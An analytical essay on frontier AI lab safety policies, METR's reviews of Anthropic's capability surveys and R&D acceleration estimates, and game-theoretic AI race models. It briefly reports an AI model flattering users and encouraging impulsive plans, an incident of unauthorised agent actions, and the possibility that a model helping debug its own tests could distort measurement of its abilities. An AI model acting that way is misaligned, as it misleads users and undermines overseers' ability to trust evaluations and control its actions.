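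But these commitments bind only weakly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The people the policy is meant to restrain therefore have a large part in rewriting it, and they are held back mainly by the embarrassment of doing so in public.

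A lab also has a reason not to notice that it has reached a threshold if doing so would trigger demanding requirements. GovAI makes this point about Anthropic's old policy, under which declaring that it had reached a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic has also kept revising its definitions. In July 2026, it specified that the research threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the revised threshold, though the revision could have looked like a way to avoid doing so.

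### When the tests are unclear

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

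Expected utility can explain this choice. If adopting the safeguards means losing 10 units of utility and a catastrophe would mean losing 2,000, the safeguards are worth having if they cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable. Ellsberg's rule also explains the choice, and it favours the safeguards more strongly because it gives extra weight to the worst estimate.

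Rule-following is at least as good an explanation. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If they couldn't, they had to use the stronger safeguards, whatever they thought those safeguards were worth. The rule was already cautious, so the May 2025 decision may show only that the company followed it. A shifted reference point has less support, because Anthropic's account doesn't mention a target it was trying to reach or a loss it was trying to recover. Separating the other explanations would take a case in which the rule required something the company thought too expensive.

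### When rivals don't wait

A month earlier, OpenAI had added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

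On an expected utility account, a rival's release matters because it can change how much harm the lab's own release would add. Suppose OpenAI thought that releasing a model would add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. With the earlier figures, the release would be worth 37, less than the value of delay. If a rival then released an equally dangerous model, people who wanted to misuse one would already have it, so OpenAI's release might add only one point and be worth 79. Leaders whose reference point had shifted would feel behind, and would be tempted to loosen the rules even if their release still added three points.

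The clause's conditions are meant to allow the former and exclude the latter. Whether they succeed depends on how OpenAI applies them, which can't be judged from the wording alone. If OpenAI invokes the clause, the evidence to look for is estimates of the added risk made before and after the rival's release. The danger is that a company in a hurry will judge the added risk to be small, an objection GovAI raises to a similar clause in Anthropic's old policy.

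That clause was originally an exception for an "extreme emergency". In 2024 Anthropic broadened it, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless understood the policy as a promise to pause, and according to GovAI, Anthropic didn't correct them.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. It said the tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for more capable models. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would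 lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The new policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

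Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter, a director at METR, liked the new emphasis on publishing risks but worried about "frog-boiling". Without a clear line, a company can justify each small increase in danger and never reach a point where it has to stop. GovAI thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It also noted that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, whereas a report admitting to high risk isn't. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. GovAI still came to view the new policy fairly favourably, because it doubted that Anthropic would have kept the promise and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

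Anthropic's main argument fits expected utility well. If delay is worth d, a lab should release when the chance of a catastrophe is below (100 − d)/2,100. Anthropic was in effect saying that d is low, perhaps negative, when others don't wait. At d = −20, the limit rises to 5.7%. The conclusion depends on d, but the argument contains no estimate of it. GovAI accepts that the collective problem is real, but that doesn't show that a pause by Anthropic would have made the world less safe, since a pause might also have prompted governments or rivals to act.

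A shifted reference point would lead to much the same language, because leaders who regard their place at the front as something they own will see a pause as a loss and will also talk about competitors racing ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in front could eventually help to distinguish the two explanations. A lab that is far ahead loses little by delaying, so if it maximises expected utility, it has a good reason to use up some of its lead. Leaders who measure losses from their current lead would be reluctant to give up any of it. So far the promise fits both explanations, because it concerns a choice Anthropic has not yet faced.

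Someone who followed rules would have kept the old policy or used its escape clause. Cyert and March add a third response, changing a target that the organisation can't meet. Anthropic had done this before on a small scale. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and the change is also what one would expect from a firm that adjusts its targets to its results. Such a firm can also raise its targets. In April 2026, after launching its planned security projects, the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

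Anthropic seems to be aware of this tendency. Its current policy says it will try to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The word "simply" still allows the company to lower a goal it can't achieve if it has another reason as well. The published reasons for the February change can't show whether the company was correcting a bad rule or giving up on a demanding one, but internal estimates from before the change might. If staff had concluded, before the old standard began to look impossible to meet, that a unilateral pause would increase the total risk, that would favour the expected utility account.

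Anthropic has slowed down twice since it dropped the promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in July, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. The pause looks like the search Cyert and March describe, which starts when something goes wrong. In November, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

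The November delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the research threshold met, and the work it made time for is close to what the policy lists at that threshold. The threshold may therefore have influenced what the company focused on, even though it didn't require a delay. An expected utility maximiser might have made the same choice because it judged six weeks of security work to be worth more than six weeks of lead. It is also hard to say what Anthropic lost by delaying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

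## How safety teams judge what their models can do

A safety threshold can guide a lab only if staff can tell when a model has reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before rewriting its policy, its threshold for automated research was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company had hoped to rule this out with automated tests, since a model that did badly on them clearly couldn't do the job. But Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set as the limit, so the tests could no longer rule it out. They couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold either, because most of them were short tasks, and a researcher has to complete long projects with other people.

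Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees. A new Takeoff Intel team compiled the evidence, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Under time pressure, staff also used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such work to distort the measurement of its abilities, but it had found no sign of such aims and thought the risk was small.

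### Sixteen answers

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace a junior researcher or engineer with the scaffolding available then or in the near future. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and keeps track of its work. Some employees thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. On one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance. The employees' answers therefore depended on how much better they imagined the scaffolding could be.

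For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the questions from a survey of Anthropic employees and summaries of how Anthropic had handled the answers, both supplied by Anthropic. On the most important question, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 employees at first chose a different answer, and Anthropic messaged them to find out what they had meant.

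Anthropic said these five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. But one of them never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, yet still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

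METR also worried about the follow-ups, because an employee may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The choice of whom to contact can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Some of the other 11 people may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds if asked to reconsider. Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied a higher risk, so only those were likely to change.

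METR's other objections concerned the survey's wording. Anthropic had called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in a note at the top that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level. The label on the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do, though it treated the issue as minor. The concern is reasonable, given how much the wording affected the choices of McNeil's respondents. But nobody gave a neutral version of the survey to a comparable group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

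The evidence that people misunderstood the question is stronger. Hullman and colleagues argued that researchers can judge someone's answer only if that person knew what the task was. If several respondents had a different threshold in mind, researchers can't tell from their first answers what they believed about the real threshold or how well they reasoned about it.

### What an answer below 50% leaves open

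METR considered the lowest option a more serious problem than the follow-ups or the title. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 15 people had thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%.

In the earlier release example, releasing was better than delaying only if the chance of a catastrophe was below about 2.4%, so an answer of "below 50%" includes figures on both sides of the break-even point. However, the two probabilities are about different things. The 2.4% is a chance of catastrophe, while Anthropic's employees were judging the chance that a model had a certain ability, and a model might have that ability without causing any harm. Let k be the chance that the model has the ability, and c the chance of a catastrophe if it does. If a catastrophe could come about only through this ability, then

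chance of catastrophe = k × c

The table gives the result for three values of k, all of which fit the lowest answer in the survey.

| Chance of the ability (k) | Catastrophe, if c is 1% | Catastrophe, if c is 10% | Catastrophe, if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 49% | 0.49% | 4.9% | 24.5% |

If c is below about 4.8%, the lowest answer is enough to justify release in the example, whatever figure the employee had in mind. If c is 10%, release is justified only when k is below about 24%, and that answer doesn't show whether k is that low. A decision based on the survey therefore also requires an estimate of c, which Anthropic's employees weren't asked to give in this question.

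METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. If an answer below 1% were honest and accurate, the chance of catastrophe would be below 1% even if the ability were certain to lead to one. That would settle the example with a loss of 2,000 units. With a loss of 20,000 units, the limit on the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.25%, so the same answer would be enough only if c, the chance that the ability leads to catastrophe, were below about 25%.

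A finer scale would show more precisely what employees believe, but it wouldn't make their beliefs accurate. METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and doubted even more that they can judge the most a model they have barely used could do with better scaffolding. It recommended surveying more people and reporting how long each had worked with the model. Surveying more people would reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but would do little about mistakes that colleagues share because they have seen the same demonstrations and read the same internal messages.

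METR also found two gaps in the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, the risk from automated research was low. But AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for instance if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, assuming that dangerous automation would show up in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence comparing the fields.

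### Judging badly and choosing badly

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

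Some of that evidence didn't exist in February. Months of uneventful public use can show that Anthropic was right about the model, but not that it had good grounds at the time of release. Anthropic did have more evidence than it published, including examples of the model's mistakes and internal measures of the pace of progress. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough without the outside evidence.

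A weak judgement doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed the research threshold needed the security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own aims. Anthropic had promised to write one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 a few days after the model's release.

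In expected utility theory, information is valuable to a decision maker only if it might change what she does. Since Anthropic was going to apply both safeguards anyway, a better survey might not have changed its choice of safeguards. The survey still had some value, because a very alarming result might have persuaded Anthropic's leaders to go beyond the policy. METR's criticisms are evidence that Anthropic erred in judging a probability, or at least in reporting how firmly the evidence supported its judgment, but not that it chose badly given what it believed.

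Anthropic also used the survey in its February risk report to tell outsiders that the risk was very low. The survey's faults matter more there because readers can't add safeguards to make up for a weak estimate. They can only decide how far to trust the conclusion, and for that they need to know that the survey's lowest answer went up to 50%.

### An estimate just below two

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's policy had a new threshold, which would be met if AI progress doubled in speed and AI had plausibly contributed substantially to the increase. In the public version of its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models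 Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) uses METR's account to compare it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the company had plausibly exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated that one early measure in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

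If the figure was 1.97, the public wording was not false, but a reader told only that the figure was below the threshold would probably assume a safe margin. Suppose the true figure follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1.97 and an 80% chance of lying between 1.3 and 3. The chance that it exceeds 2 is then about 48%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate leaned high, and the median should be 1.7 with the same proportional spread, the chance is still about 31%. These ranges are only illustrative, but under either one, "not yet" left out a substantial chance that the true figure was already above the threshold.

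METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* appeared in November 2026. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. The two judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Whether to declare a threshold crossed is a choice as well as a judgement. Suppose that a false alarm costs a lab 1 unit in unnecessary reports and precautions, while failing to declare a real crossing costs 5. If p is the chance that the lab has crossed, declaring is the better choice when

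5p > 1 − p

or when p is above about 17%. With those costs, a lab should declare at 48% and also at 31%. If a false alarm costs as much as a missed crossing, it should declare only above 50%, and staying silent is right at either figure. Two people could therefore accept Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 and its doubts about that estimate, and still disagree about what it should have announced in August. METR's calculation bears on the estimate. To show that Anthropic made the wrong choice, a critic would also need to say what a false alarm costs, and compare that with the cost of a late warning.

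The policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, so a lab that is close to doubling and getting faster has some reason to declare early. Anthropic's declaration of 10 November rested on such expectations and came five days after METR published its review. Either METR's criticism or new internal forecasts may have persuaded the company, and the timing fits both explanations.

### Faster work and faster progress

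Alongside the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or three times.

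Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines a model's results on many tests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for errors in the scores but not for the choice of method. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other labs, the estimate fell to 1.4.

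The spread of difficulty matters because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a lab's best score rises by 10 points in one year and by 20 in the next. Progress has doubled only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the index. If the hard tasks at the top are closer together in difficulty than the index's makers assumed, the last 20 points may represent only as much improvement as 12 points lower down, in which case progress has sped up by just 20%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities determine how large one difference is compared with another, but an index of test results does so only if its assumptions about difficulty are right.

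METR's unreleased data also helped with the question of whether the pace of progress had changed lastingly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the findings together with Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

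News reports tended to omit the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by describing Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks with gradable results, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work such as deciding which research question to pursue.

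In October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls about how much the company's best internal model had sped up their own work. On average, they thought it had done so about 12-fold. METR gave these polls little weight. But even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, it doesn't conflict with METR's estimate of two, because a company's models don't improve 12 times faster just because its employees finish their own tasks 12 times faster.

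One reason is that some stages of research don't speed up. If AI makes a share s of a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

The whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster when s is 50%, and about 5.7 times faster when s is 90%. A team that writes its code in an afternoon may still wait days for a training run, and it has to share a limited supply of chips with every other team whose code is now ready sooner.

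People also use the time they save to do work they would previously have skipped. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to pass over certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If they used to pick the most promising experiments, the additional ones are probably worth less on average, so doing ten times as many would be worth less than ten times as much.

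METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey it reported in May. It asked one question about how much faster AI tools made people around March 2026 and three about how much more value those people produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Reporting only the speed result would therefore have made AI look about 1.5 to 2 times as helpful as reporting only the value results. METR regards such surveys as a cheap complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

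Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines what it would mean for AI to speed up a company's labour fourfold. The company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's measure of utility, this definition depends on finding a point of indifference. Its precision helps, but few people could apply it with confidence. An employee who votes for "12 times" in a Slack poll probably hasn't made this comparison. The post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had produced a fourfold speed-up in this sense.

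Counting code avoids having to ask people, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and much depends on whether each line is in fact as useful, since AI models may write longer code for the same purpose. His estimate also covers only researchers' output, while how fast models improve depends on other things too, such as computing power.

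### How well people judge AI's help

METR's doubts about employees' estimates came partly from an experiment it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

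The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools are now much better. METR began a follow-up but decided that the data were unreliable, partly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). If the developers who benefit most stay away, the study will underestimate the average benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't measure time properly when a developer had several AI agents working at once. From talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

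The experiment is still useful evidence about self-assessment. The developers were wrong about whether AI helped them at all, even after doing the work. The people in the Slack polls have much better tools, so their belief that AI helps is far more likely to be true. But the figure of 12 needs evidence besides their impressions.

People may also underestimate AI's effects, so it would be a mistake to divide every estimate by some fixed number. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, these forecasters guessed too low. Thaler could use people's errors to predict behaviour because the errors ran in one direction. The direction of errors about AI's effects seems to depend on who is judging and what they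 are asked about, so an outsider can't correct a safety team's estimate without knowing how the team arrived at it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, about an update it had made to the model behind ChatGPT the previous month. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Before the launch, the model had done well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went ahead because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

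Part of the error was in judging the evidence. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model is likely to do well in a trial of whether users like it. The good result was therefore no reason to dismiss the testers' unease. But leaders who judged the evidence correctly could still have chosen badly. Suppose a week's investigation would have done OpenAI 1 unit of harm and launching a seriously flawed model would have done 20. Investigating is then worthwhile if it would reliably catch the flaw and the chance of one is above 5%. A warning from several experienced testers might well put the chance above that threshold.

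OpenAI didn't publish probabilities, so an outsider can't tell whether its leaders thought the chance of a problem was negligible or accepted a chance they should have investigated. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, which should improve its estimates. It also said it would block launches over worrying behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good, which changes how it acts on a given estimate.

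Google DeepMind made two statements about AI's role in its research that seem to conflict. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch (2026) notes that the model's documentation lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. But in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

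Both statements could be true, because a lab can compare its progress with what it achieved in the past or with what it would now achieve without AI. Suppose a lab's progress would have slowed to 60% of its old rate without AI, because the easy improvements had run out, but AI brought it back to 100%. The lab is then moving no faster than it did in the past, but about 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI.

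The same distinction affects the figures for Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration there to AI. If progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI again made it about 1.67 times as fast. In these examples AI helps both labs equally, although only one is moving faster than before. Google DeepMind may instead have changed its mind between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders would need the company's estimate of what it could have done without AI to decide between these explanations.

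No outside evaluator has published a comparable study of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's estimates. Anthropic gave METR the material it used to criticise the title of the company's survey, count the people the company contacted again, and compare a public sentence with a private one. Ranking labs by the number of documented errors would put Anthropic near the bottom largely because it shared this material, and would give every lab a motive to disclose less.

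Anthropic also limited what METR could publish. In the spring it could have blocked METR's review of its February report entirely, but it let the review appear without redactions. In the autumn it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

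## Models of AI races and what people do when they play one

Formal race models are about a lab's choice of how fast to go while rivals build similar AI systems. A lab would face this choice even with a perfect estimate of its own risk.

### Cutting precautions to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

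A team's utility is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε/n. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

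se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If there are two teams but e is 0.5, both take full precautions.

Every team in this model judges the risk correctly. In the two-team race, the chance of disaster is 50% and each team has an expected utility of 0.25. Each would have 0.5 if both took full precautions, but neither gains by being more careful alone.

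Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If everyone can see that the top team leads by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning this way gives it a utility of s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the lead averages a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

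Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, the strongest team wins and only weak teams take risks. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

### Racing towards something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

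The most surprising result is that firms race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. The expected payoff turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −200 to everyone, and whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Building AGI has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the firm would rather nobody did. But if a rival will build it regardless, staying out is worth −80, and racing with an even chance of winning is worth −50.

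The critical number of firms also matters for policy. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. A firm in the model also has a reason to commit publicly to moving slowly, since rivals who believe the commitment should slow down too.

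In both of these models, each developer chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety knowledge draws level. Both patterns are possible at intermediate risk.

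The three models make similar assumptions about what goes on in a developer's head:

| Model | What developers believe | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, and everyone knows by how much | The highest expected utility, with disaster the worst outcome and their own success the best |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first is extremely valuable, and AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms every firm | The highest expected payoff |
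| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms know how the risk rises as capabilities outrun safety, and can see each other's capabilities | The highest expected profits over time, with disaster mattering only because it ends them |

These models are normative theories of how each developer should pursue its aims, because the developers in them do not overweight small probabilities, measure losses relative to a rival's position, or argue with colleagues about whether the risk is 1% or 3%. Anyone who uses the models to forecast what real labs will do needs a further argument.

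Modellers who share this view of developers still reach different conclusions. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait too long because each wants to learn from the others' experiments.

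The papers also differ on transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. A government deciding whether labs should disclose their internal models would get opposite advice depending on whether it treats the race as one decision or a long series of them.

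### Does competition weed out bad decisions?

Economists can use these models while admitting that no chief executive calculates a Nash equilibrium, by appealing to Friedman's as-if defence. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, Friedman supposes that expert billiard players shoot as if they had calculated the physics. He explains that we trust this hypothesis because players who couldn't somehow get much the same results wouldn't be experts. He argued similarly that companies whose behaviour strayed far from maximising returns would probably not stay in business for long.

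Friedman saw little value in asking businessmen how they decide, and compared it to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He wanted economists to compare a theory's predictions with those of its rivals, one problem at a time. He expected a model of perfect competition to predict the effect of a cigarette tax on prices quite well. But it would have poorly predicted how the same companies responded to wartime price controls, because they increased production when the model implied a cut.

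An as-if model of labs might predict their prices well and their handling of catastrophic risk badly, because labs get much quicker feedback on prices. A lab that charges too much loses customers within weeks, while one that takes too much catastrophic risk gets no comparable feedback until a catastrophe happens.

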